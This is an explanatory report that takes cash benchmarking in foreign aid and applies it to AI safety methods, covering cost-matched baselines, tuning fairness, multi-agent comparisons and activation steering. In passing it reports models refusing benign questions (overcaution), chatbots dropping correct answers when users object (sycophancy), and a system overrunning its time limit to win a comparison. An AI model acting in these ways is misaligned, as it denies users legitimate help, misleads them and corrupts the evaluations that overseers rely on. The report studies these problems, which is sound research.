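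The extrapolation is less worrying because the line was almost flat. An additional $100 of cash made no significant difference to any of the 17 outcomes. The benefits must fall to zero as the payment does, so the comparison assumes that they had not yet fallen much at $332. The results for assets, livestock and life satisfaction changed little when McIntosh and Zeitlin fitted curves or left out one of the payments. Estimated income was always higher with cash, but the difference was not always significant.

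The donor's cost per person does not include trainees' time, which makes the training look better in the comparison. Trainees spent an average of 23 hours per week in class while their courses ran. If they would otherwise have worked or looked after children, they had to give up some of that to attend, while people who received cash did not.

### Training on top of cash

Many aid programmes combine several kinds of help because their designers expect each part to make the others work better. For example, someone who has learned to run a business may still need money to open one. The trial could test this because 203 people received both the training and the $410 payment.

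People who received both training and cash gained less on every main outcome than the separate effects of the two added together, and the shortfall was significant for hours worked. On most outcomes they did about as well as people who received only the $410 in cash, although the combination cost almost twice as much.

But training plus $410 compares well with the largest cash payment, $750. The two cost about the same to provide, at $840 and $847 per person. People who received the combination knew much more about business than those who received $750. They may also have consumed more and felt more satisfied, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The combination did better in this comparison because raising the payment from $410 to $750 brought few further benefits.

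Training did worse than cash among people who had received nothing, but about as well as more cash, or better, among people who had already received a substantial payment. A donor can use the first result to decide whether to replace cash with training, and the second to decide what to add to an existing cash programme.

### Three and a half years later

The researchers surveyed the same people again in late 2021. *Youth Employment and Productivity* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) reports that the effects of both programmes had shrunk by about half. Training and cash of equal cost did not differ significantly at the usual 95% level, though training still had a slight lead in business knowledge.

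Both programmes still had effects. Former trainees were 11 percentage points more likely than the control group to be running a business, and their productive assets were worth 92% more. Cash recipients' productive assets were worth between 139% and 297% more, depending on the size of the payment. But the effects of cash on income had largely faded, and its effects on consumption had become small and uncertain.

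The COVID-19 pandemic makes these figures hard to interpret. Rwanda imposed three strict lockdowns in the two years before the survey, and the control group lost about 63% of the value of its productive assets between the two surveys. The fading may therefore reflect the lockdowns as much as the training or cash.

The late survey also does not show that the two programmes had become equally good. When both effects shrink by half, the gap between them shrinks too, and a trial of the same size may no longer detect it. Taking both surveys together, McIntosh and Zeitlin judge that cash had the larger overall effect on income, consumption and life satisfaction. People who received the cash earlier also had longer to use it, which a single late survey does not capture.

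### Food or cash

Researchers have compared cash with food far more often than with any other kind of aid. McIntosh and Zeitlin summarise five such studies and describe a fairly consistent pattern in which food aid raises calorie intake more than cash does, while cash gives people a more varied diet. For an agency trying to prevent hunger, food aid clearly does better on the outcome it was designed to improve, but cash may be the better choice if the agency is more concerned about a lack of vitamins or protein.

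Cash can also raise prices when many families receive it in a place with little food for sale, and neighbours who received nothing then have to pay more. McIntosh and Zeitlin cite studies that found this harm, and another study suggesting that poor families in remote areas may prefer food to cash because shops run short at certain times of year.

The World Bank's *Cash or In-Kind Transfers* (2024) concludes that, across many countries and programmes, cash is generally more effective than food or vouchers at reducing poverty and improving health, nutrition and food security. It also warns that the studies' settings and aims differ so much that it is difficult to pick one best form of aid.

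Food is expensive to buy, store and transport. According to the World Bank's *Cash Transfers Overview and Ten Key Messages* (2024), 83 cents of each donor dollar reach people when aid comes as cash, and 54 cents when it comes as food. Trials that match food and cash only by the value people receive don't account for this difference.

The best results sometimes come from adding something to cash. In Bangladesh, Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy (2025) ran two linked trials of food, cash, a mixture of the two, and either food or cash with nutrition counselling. Only cash with counselling improved children's growth, raising height for age by about 0.25 standard deviations. But they tested counselling with cash in one region and with food in another, so the trials don't directly compare the two combinations.

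Vouchers can fix some of the problems of food aid without a switch to cash. *Use it or produce it* (Edwards 2026) describes how Indonesia replaced rice deliveries with electronic food vouchers for almost 19 million households. McIntosh and Zeitlin cite research from Indonesia that found the vouchers had positive effects because more of the aid reached the intended households and the food was better. These gains came from better delivery, but a researcher comparing food with cash could easily mistake them for an advantage of cash itself.

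### Programmes with many parts

Some programmes, like Gikuriro, tackle poverty or hunger in many ways at once. Center for Global Development (2026) criticises one in Madagascar that included about 18 different interventions and at least eight kinds of volunteer-led community group. It argues that having so many parts adds to overheads and takes money away from the parts that work best. It also cites a five-year food security project in Ethiopia that had no effect on household consumption in a randomised evaluation.

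These examples show that complicated programmes can fail, but complexity isn't always a mistake. The best counterexample is the graduation model, which grew out of BRAC's Targeting the Ultra-Poor programme. It usually combines cash or an asset such as livestock with training and a way to save. Dean Karlan, an economist who has evaluated such programmes, says in Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid* that about 30 randomised trials have tested the model, often but not always finding striking effects on long-run income.

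Most of those trials compared the model with no programme, but one in Uganda compared it with cash. *Cash-Plus* (Sedlmayr, Shah and Sulaiman, 2020) tested a programme of grants, training and mentoring against simpler versions, including one that gave participants the cost of the training and mentoring as extra cash. Simplifying the programme tended to weaken its effects. This is the clearest case in this section of a programme broadly outperforming cash alone. Because that programme included a cash grant, its success is an argument for adding the right support to cash rather than replacing cash with goods.

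Adding support does not always help. *What is the best way to tackle poverty in Ethiopia?* (Tanis, 2026) reports on a study of cash, therapy and other approaches. Cash helped, but the effect of therapy was less clear.

### What 115 studies say about cash

A donor can't run a new trial for every programme, but can compare a programme's results with an estimate of what cash usually achieves. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest such estimate, from 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries.

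They included only randomised trials in which the control group received little or no cash. They left out programmes that paid people only if they met continuing conditions, such as sending their children to school, and programmes that combined cash with something costly like training. They then divided each effect by the amount transferred, so that a $100 programme and a $1,000 programme could contribute to the same estimate.

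On average, cash improved ten of the thirteen main outcomes, including consumption, income, school enrolment, food security, psychological well-being and children's height for age. The estimates for hours worked, weight for age and stunting were also positive but not statistically clear. People who received cash were more likely to work, which is evidence against the worry that cash makes people idle.

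Families who received regular payments consumed more of the money while the payments were still arriving, and families who received a single large payment invested more of it. Two years or more after a lump sum or the last regular payment, the effect on consumption had faded modestly, while the effect on assets had held steady. Few studies followed people for more than four years.

Crosta and colleagues also found that benefits rose roughly in proportion to the size of the payment. This is consistent with Gikuriro, where the researchers could not rule out proportional benefits for the main outcomes. In the job-training trial, however, larger payments achieved little more than smaller ones, perhaps partly because even the smallest payment was worth more than a year's average income per person. Because Crosta and colleagues compared whole studies rather than individual households, their analysis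 could miss a point at which more money stops helping a particular group. Donors should therefore be cautious about applying its average to payments much larger than the ones it covered.

The worldwide average also can't replace a direct comparison when the setting is unusual. Cash improves children's height on average, but the small payments in the Gikuriro study had no measurable effect on height within a year. A programme that did no better than the worldwide average for cash might still have done better than cash in its own villages.

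### How funders used cash as a benchmark

Daniel Handel, a USAID official, started the experiments. By 2018 there were six in four countries, according to NPR (2018). USAID's *Cash Benchmarking* lists the countries as Rwanda, Liberia, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It describes the benchmark as a minimum standard for programmes that help individuals, households or villages, and rules it out for vaccination campaigns, public infrastructure and economic policy reform.

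Some of these studies compared cash with no aid, which gives a benchmark for later comparisons with other programmes. *The Dynamic Effects of Cash Transfers* (Aggarwal, Aker and colleagues, 2022) compared villages in Liberia and Malawi that received $250, $500 or $750 per household with villages that received nothing. Food security improved and stayed higher until the surveys ended, about one year later in Liberia and two years later in Malawi. But the researchers found no effect on non-farm income at any point, whereas the young Rwandans' incomes had risen sharply after 18 months. A job programme in Malawi would therefore have a much lower benchmark to beat on income than Huguka Dukore had in Rwanda.

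As USAID's chief economist from November 2022, Karlan tried to make such comparisons routine. His office reviewed the cost-effectiveness of proposed awards above $100 million and, by its own count, helped move about $1.7 billion towards programmes with stronger evidence or better evaluations. He told Statecraft that ten proposed programmes may all be better than doing nothing, but they can't all be better than one another.

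Karlan's rule was "You should always be able to beat X", with X depending on the goal. For poverty and livelihoods, X was often cash. For learning in primary schools, he preferred two teaching methods to cash, because the evidence that cash alone raises test results is weak. These methods, structured lesson plans for teachers and grouping children by what they already know, had repeatedly produced strong results at modest cost. Any new school programme would have to do better than these, and one that did so consistently would become the next benchmark.

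In October 2024, USAID's *Direct Monetary Transfers for Development Outcomes* recommended making cash a core part of the agency's development work. GiveDirectly, which delivered the cash in the benchmarking studies, traces the change to those studies. That is plausible, but GiveDirectly had an obvious interest in the outcome, and USAID had other evidence about cash by then.

The policy did not last. About six months later, Common Dreams reports, a State Department spokesperson said the Trump administration was ending some awards "because they provided cash-based assistance", citing concerns about misuse and accountability. The government cut USAID's programmes by 83%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Foreign Aid at a Crossroads* (2026), and Karlan resigned in February 2025. Edwards writes that USAID had included some of Karlan's reforms in its calls for funding proposals, which the government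 cancelled as it dismantled the agency. None of this followed from the trials, which had found little evidence that recipients waste cash.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, uses cash as a unit of measurement. It estimates how much good a programme does per dollar and expresses this as a multiple of the good done by cash transfers. GiveWell can therefore compare mosquito nets with vitamin supplements without a trial of each against cash, but it has to judge how much saving a life is worth compared with raising someone's income. In 2024, it concluded that GiveDirectly's cash programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously estimated, but it kept the old value as its unit so that earlier and later estimates remained comparable.

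In October 2026, Karlan set out his broader argument in *The Why and How of Foreign Aid*. As Edwards summarises it, donors have to decide which problems to work on and how to do the most per dollar for a given problem. Comparisons with cash mostly help with the second decision. A programme can be the cheapest way to achieve something and still be a poor use of money if another problem matters more.

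Karlan also argues that donors should not set evaluation budgets as a fixed share of a programme's cost. They should spend more on evidence when it could influence a lot of future spending and little is already known, and less when the decision has already been made on political grounds. Gikuriro was a good candidate by this rule, since one USAID bureau was spending about $400 million a year on similar programmes. The trial cost far less than that, so even a modest improvement in how the agency spent that money would have paid for it.

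## Choosing the cheap baseline for a safety method and matching its cost

Karlan's rule at USAID was that a programme should always beat some cheap alternative, and the choice of alternative depends on the programme's goal. The rule carries over well to AI safety methods. To apply it, a developer has to say what the method is for, choose the simplest alternative that might do the same job, add up the costs of both, and give both the same chance to perform well.

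### State the goal and who pays

The goal has to be specific enough for a researcher to identify an alternative and a way to test it. "Make the chatbot safer" is too vague. If the goal is to stop the chatbot from dropping a correct answer when the user objects, the researcher can write an instruction to that effect and test it on a set of questions. The goal should also include the conditions of use, because a prompt is no alternative when anyone can download the model's weights and run it without the prompt.

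In Rwanda, McIntosh and Zeitlin counted costs from the donor's point of view. A safety method often burdens several groups. The developer pays for data and training, the company that runs the chatbot pays for each query, and users wait longer or have reasonable requests refused. If the company counts only its own spending, it will think a prompt that makes the chatbot overcautious is cheap, because it leaves out the effect on users.

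Safety training may also reduce usefulness more for some users than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much usefulness safety training removes from answers to harmless questions in different languages. It compares each answer with one from a model without safety training. Otherwise, a model's existing weakness in a language would look like an effect of safety training.

### Pick what a competent developer would try first

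The baseline should be whatever a competent developer would try before inventing a new method, usually a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning or a filter. The steering benchmark AxBench includes prompting as a baseline for this reason.

Sometimes a method has two obvious baselines, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about it. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared a group of copies of one model, which debated a question, with a single copy that reasoned at length. With Falcon3-7B, the group scored 91.4% on school mathematics problems and the single copy scored 81.5%. But developers can also use self-consistency, in which the copies answer separately and the most common answer is chosen. This gave the same advantage without any debate. A researcher who had tested only the single copy would have credited debate with a gain of about ten points that came from asking the model several times.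 When two baselines both take little compute, it is worth running both and comparing the method with the better one.

### List the costs

Language models read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words), and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A safety method can add tokens to every query, but most of its other costs are one-time.

| Cost | When it arises | How to report it |
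|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Once | Money |
| Training compute | Once | Money, or amount of computation |
| Researcher time, including tuning | Once | Money, with hours and number of trials |
| Extra tokens | Every query | Money, with tokens read and written |
| Delay | Every query | Seconds |
| Capability cost | Every query | Change in usefulness, on its own scale |

The first four can be measured in the same currency. To add one-off costs to running costs, the developer divides the one-off costs by the number of queries the system will handle. Which method is cheaper can depend on that number. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) did extra work upfront to find cheaper prompts for a question-answering system. With one model, this cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the system became cheaper overall after 1,350 tasks.

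A system that uses more tokens can still cost less, so matching two systems on total tokens may not match their costs. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared one model with several cooperating models at writing reports on failed software tests. The single model used more tokens in total, but most of the extra tokens were repeated input that the provider had stored and charged less for. The single model cost about half as much per report and took about 40 seconds instead of 130.

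Whether to measure cost in money depends on who is making the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that buyers use actual prices. They recommend that researchers who want to know whether an idea works hold computation constant instead, because prices fall over time and differ between providers. They criticise a chart from the AI company Mistral that used the number of weights active at one time as a stand-in for cost. Two models looked about equally expensive on that measure, but one provider charged twice as much for Mistral's model.

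Delay and lost capability have no agreed value in money. Five extra seconds hardly matter for a report that runs overnight, but they matter a great deal in a conversation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a procedure for comparing groups of models with single ones, therefore records six resources without adding them together: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent answers and the use of outside tools.

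Researchers disagree on how to measure the capability a model loses to a safety method, which they often call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures refusals instead, and found that models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how hard a method is to build into an existing training process. A method could do well on one measure and badly on another, so a developer should choose the measure that covers the harm the method is most likely to do.

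The lack of a common unit matters most when a safer option is also less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models on two safety datasets. The dataset that restored safety more effectively also reduced accuracy more, so deciding which is better requires a judgement about how much accuracy the extra safety is worth. Researchers can make that judgement before seeing the results by setting a limit on lost capability, as Anthropic did when it rejected any method that significantly lowered its models' general test results. The limit should apply to the baseline too, because a badly written prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

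### Tune both sides equally

Tuning means trying different settings or wordings and keeping the best. Developers often spend months doing this for their own method, then run the baseline once with settings from an older paper. This difference alone can make the method appear better than the baseline.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning Rate Matters* with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones. Other researchers have proposed many improved versions, including PiSSA. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with both LoRA and PiSSA, at many learning rates. The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each training step.

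| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 for both | 9.12% | 13.67% | PiSSA wins by 4.6 points |
| 0.0011 for both | 19.83% | 15.53% | LoRA wins by 4.3 points |
| The best one for each | 20.46% | 20.68% | No real difference |

PiSSA works best at a lower learning rate than LoRA, so testing both at the same rate can favour either method. Lee and colleagues also examined 64 papers on versions of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that the comparison also depended on the learning rate for another version, which led plain LoRA by 11 points at a very low rate. At better rates, plain LoRA scored higher than most of the versions meant to improve on it.

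The problem also occurs in pretraining. Several research groups have claimed that their optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, train models up to twice as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested.

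The size of the tuning budget can also change which method performs best. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared two ways of tuning the Adam optimiser. On classification tasks, adjusting only the learning rate worked better on average with up to 16 trials, but adjusting every setting overtook it on three of those tasks when more trials were allowed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that some rankings of algorithms stayed sensitive to the tuning budget even after scores had begun to level off. A developer with the resources should therefore report the comparison at more than one tuning budget.

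Safety researchers can't avoid tuning their baselines by borrowing settings. Many of them use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, concludes that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and goal. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a refinement of DPO, sets a good example by listing every setting tried for its baselines, which amounts to 15 trials for DPO and 20 for a rival method called SimPO.

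If the baseline is a prompt, each new wording counts as a trial, so a method that went through 20 versions should be compared with the best of 20 prompts. The developer should choose both that prompt and the final version of the method using questions that are not in the final test. The best of 20 attempts is usually partly lucky, and its score on the questions used to choose it will be too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and examines whether it can reverse the ranking of a tuned system and an untuned one. The risk grows when AI systems develop the methods, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers do, because they can make far more attempts than a person.

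The budget a developer sets may differ from the budget a system uses. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three systems received the same time limit. Two stopped when it ran out, but the third, the paper's own, checked the time only between rounds of work, so it could run past the limit. Reporting the time each system took was enough to reveal this.

### What comparisons at equal cost have found

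Much of the research on matching costs is about the accuracy of AI agents rather than their safety, so it doesn't show which safety methods work. But its lessons apply to any safety method that uses extra computing power on each query, such as having a second model check the first one's answers.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternative solutions or reflected on their mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with much simpler baselines. One reran the model up to five times if its code failed the example tests. Another did the same but made the model's output slightly more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

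The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline that added randomness. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than that baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its proposed coding agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. The agents' developers had credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from repeated attempts.

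Such tests have since become much larger. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. This cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, so expense is rarely a good reason to leave out a simple baseline.

More recent studies ask whether several cooperating models do better than one model with the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that cooperating models write after reading C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from:

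**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In principle, a single model that reads everything can do at least as well as one that reads only other models' messages. The argument assumes that the single model makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't, so whether it does as well in practice has to be tested by experiment.

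Tran and Kiela gave one model and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens and asked them questions that require several facts. With only 100 tokens, teams that debated averaged 37.0% and the single model 29.0%. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and the debating teams 38.8%, and with 10,000 the two were almost level. The single model also used fewer of its tokens. But when the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked in sequence did clearly better than the single model. Cooperation may therefore help when a single model can't easily separate useful information from misleading text.

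*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 small models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, which produced nine answers, and the baseline was a vote among nine separate answers. On average, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate was four points more accurate than a single answer but no more accurate than the vote.

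Debate and the baseline wrote almost the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each model had to read what the others had written. A researcher could call this comparison matched or badly unmatched, depending on which tokens they counted. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion here, since debate used more tokens and still didn't outperform the baseline.

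*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single model in customer-service conversations, and limited the tokens the team could write rather than its total tokens. In a pilot, a single model read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would have mostly penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single model wrote in a fairly long conversation. It still did worse than the single model in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, and by 28 points on average in the main analysis.

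But this team had a serious handicap. The model that planned the work was never given the descriptions of the tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change customer records were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance and report missing it. Their result counts against this team, but not against a better-built one. A fair comparison needs a working method as well as a well-tuned baseline. Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault in the more complicated method: long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in. Fixing this turned a deficit of 1.8 points into a tie.

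Cooperation sometimes clearly helps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with a matched limit on the number of steps. On financial analysis, where models could research different parts of a question at once, the best kind of team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, the worst kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. A comparison on only one of these tasks would have been badly misleading about cooperation in general.

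Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a rule for cases where the method and the baseline used different amounts of resources. If the baseline used no more resources than the method and did at least as well, the method has no advantage. A comparison shows that the method has an advantage only if the baseline used at least as many resources and still did worse. If the method beat a baseline that used fewer resources, we still don't know whether it has an advantage.

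This kind of check removes many apparent successes from published studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of cooperating models. Five of the studies reported results for both a single answer and a stronger baseline such as voting. Of the 123 cases where the team beat a single answer, 53 were not wins against the stronger baseline. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of cooperation, so these figures don't show how often cooperation fails in general.

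### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants its chatbot to stop abandoning correct answers when users object. It has a new training method for this and expects the chatbot to handle 2 million queries before a new model replaces it.

The training method costs $12,000 for labelled examples, $4,000 for training compute and $4,000 for 50 hours of tuning. The total is $20,000, or $10 per 1,000 queries. The method adds no tokens when people use the chatbot.

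The baseline is a prompt, which also gets 50 hours of tuning, or $2 per 1,000 queries. The provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Because the team doesn't know exactly what the training will cost, it brackets its estimate with three versions of the prompt, as McIntosh and Zeitlin did with cash:

- A short prompt adds 1,000 tokens for the model to read, which brings the total to $4 per 1,000 queries.
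- A long prompt with examples adds 3,000 tokens, for a total of $8.
- The long prompt plus a check also makes the model write 600 tokens reviewing its answer before it replies, for a total of $14.

The team tests every version on 2,000 questions where the user wrongly objects. A chatbot could pass this test by never changing its answer, so the team also uses 2,000 questions where the user's objection is right.

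| Version | Cost per 1,000 queries | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a valid correction | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | $0 | 60% | 90% | none |
| Short prompt | $4 | 72% | 89% | none |
| Long prompt | $8 | 78% | 88% | none |
| Long prompt plus check | $14 | 84% | 85% | 5 seconds |
| **Prompt interpolated to $10** | **$10** | **80%** | **87%** | **5 seconds for a third of queries** |
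| **Training method** | **$10** | **81%** | **82%** | **none** |

The method's cost is a third of the way from $8 to $14, so the interpolated score is a third of the way from 78% to 84%:

**78 + (10 − 8) ÷ (14 − 8) × (84 − 78) = 80**

The company could build this interpolated baseline. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can always mix two systems by sending each query to one or the other at random. If the company sends two thirds of its queries to the long prompt and one third to the version with the check, it will pay $10 per 1,000 queries and can expect a score of 80%.

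At equal cost, training scores one percentage point higher than prompting, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

The training method therefore beats the untreated model by 21 points and the short prompt by nine, but roughly ties with a prompt of equal cost. Although it is also five points worse at accepting valid corrections, it adds no delay. If the company can't accept a five-second delay, its best alternative is the long prompt, which scores three points lower than the method but costs $2 less. That comparison is inconclusive under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule.

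The cost assumptions can change which method comes out ahead, so they deserve as much attention as the scores. If the provider charges only a tenth of the price for prompt text that is the same in every query, the long prompt plus check costs $8.60 instead of $14. It then scores 84% to the training method's 81% and costs less. If there is no discount but the chatbot handles 20 million queries, the training method costs $1 per 1,000 queries and the short prompt $2.20, so the training method is both cheaper and better. A developer should publish the prices and the expected number of queries so that others can redo the calculation with their own figures.

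### Where the analogy with cash fails

McIntosh and Zeitlin write that cash recipients can spend the money "as they see fit", so their choices can show that a programme addressed the wrong problem. A prompt doesn't provide this check, because its author chooses the goal. If the company in the example has misjudged what its users need, the prompt and the training method will both be designed for the wrong goal, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

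No AI baseline serves as many goals as cash does. An instruction to stand by correct answers can be a baseline for methods that make a chatbot more honest, but methods that remove knowledge of dangerous chemistry need a different one, such as a filter for that material. Because each goal needs its own baseline, developers can't rank methods for different goals by how far each one beats its baseline.

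Some people think aid should work this way too. In *Cash Benchmarking: A Solution in Search of a Problem*, the Mulago Foundation, which funds anti-poverty organisations, argues that a donor who knows what an employment programme costs per job should compare it with other employment programmes, not with cash. That is debatable in aid, but an AI safety method can only be compared with other methods that have the same aim.

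Getting the baseline to use more compute is also harder. A donor can always add $50 to a transfer, but a model may not use a larger budget. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) told single models to work carefully and let them write ten times as much as usual, but all of them stopped before reaching the limit. On difficult general-knowledge questions, one model still outscored debate, with 66.7% using 619 tokens against 60.7% using 17,401. On difficult mathematics, the same instruction produced a score of only 43.5%, against 58.8% for debate. A stronger baseline for mathematics had copies of the model correct their own work without seeing each other's, and it scored 61.0% with less than a third of debate's tokens. When a prompt can't use up the budget, the developer should use the rest on another simple method, such as repeated attempts or a self-check.

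How well an AI baseline performs also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues found that cooperation tended to stop helping once a single model could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. A safety method that beats a prompt on a weak model may lose to the same prompt on a model that follows instructions better, so developers need to repeat the comparison when they change models.

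## Comparing steering methods with a prompt

In the largest comparisons, prompting a model with a short written instruction has usually worked better than steering it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could get language models to work a given concept into their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped to use for steering, did far worse. Newer steering methods have closed part of the gap, and some have beaten prompting where it is weakest, such as when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions.

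### How a steering vector works

The simplest steering vector, v, is the one described earlier for the sycophantic medical chatbot: the average activations for texts that show a concept, minus the average for texts that don't. A researcher adds a multiple of v to the chosen layer's activations, h, at every token:

**h′ = h + α·v**

The number α is the steering strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for texts about apple trees and (1, 2) for other texts. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1). At a strength of 0.5, activations of (4, 4) would become (5, 3.5). The later layers use the changed numbers, which makes the model more likely to mention apple trees.

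The vector captures every difference between the two sets of texts, including accidental ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) by drawing about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of a vector built from average activations fell by 46%, while the score of their own method, which removes directions that the concept shares with other concepts, fell by only 12%.

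### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds directions without being given a concept to look for. It learns to turn a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then to rebuild x from z. Each number in z is the activity of one feature. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the number of features active at once. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 were typically active on a given token.

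Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as baseball. But the features come without names, so researchers have to label them, often by having a language model guess what each one represents.

Every feature f has a direction, d, which is what the autoencoder adds to the rebuilt activations when that feature is active. A researcher can steer by using d in place of v in the formula above. The alternative is clamping, which holds the feature's activity at a fixed value α. The researcher replaces the feature's current activity, z_f, with α, rebuilds the activations, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Everything unrelated to the feature cancels out, which leaves:

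**x′ = x + (α − z_f)·d**

Clamping therefore also adds a vector, but it pushes less where the feature is already active.

The equivalent prompt is much simpler. In AxBench, another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote an instruction for each concept, and the instruction went before the user's request. One example from Jørgensen and Hansen begins "You are a language model that must always incorporate the concept of baseball" and ends with a request for a poem.

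A prompt also works by changing activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under a prompt and ran them through the model again with and without the prompt. The difference in activations at each token is the prompt's effect. For a prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and tiny at others. An ordinary steering vector changes activations equally at every token, including those the prompt would barely affect, which may be one reason it damages the text more than the prompt does.

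### What AxBench tested

AxBench used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Its concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. This choice should have helped the autoencoders, provided the labels were right, because every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

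Methods that learn from examples received 144 answers per concept, half of which included the concept. Researchers then tested each method on ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests to chatbots. They used five of the instructions to choose the best of several steering strengths, and the other five to score the method at that strength.

GPT-4o-mini judged each answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and writing fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

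**score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)**

Under the harmonic mean, an answer with full marks scores 2, and one with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that answers well but ignores the concept scores 0, as does one that repeats "apple" until it runs out of space. An ordinary average would give the first model 1.33.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main scores alongside its own later results. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

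| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

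LoReFT learns a small adjustment to the activations at several layers, and AxBench counts it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with AxBench. The layers in the prompt's row only show which list of concepts the prompt was tested on, since a prompt doesn't act on a single layer.

The prompt's lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where the prompt scored about 0.3 points higher. The two were level on Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder features averaged less than a fifth of the prompt's score. They were also not competitive at detecting concepts, the benchmark's other task.

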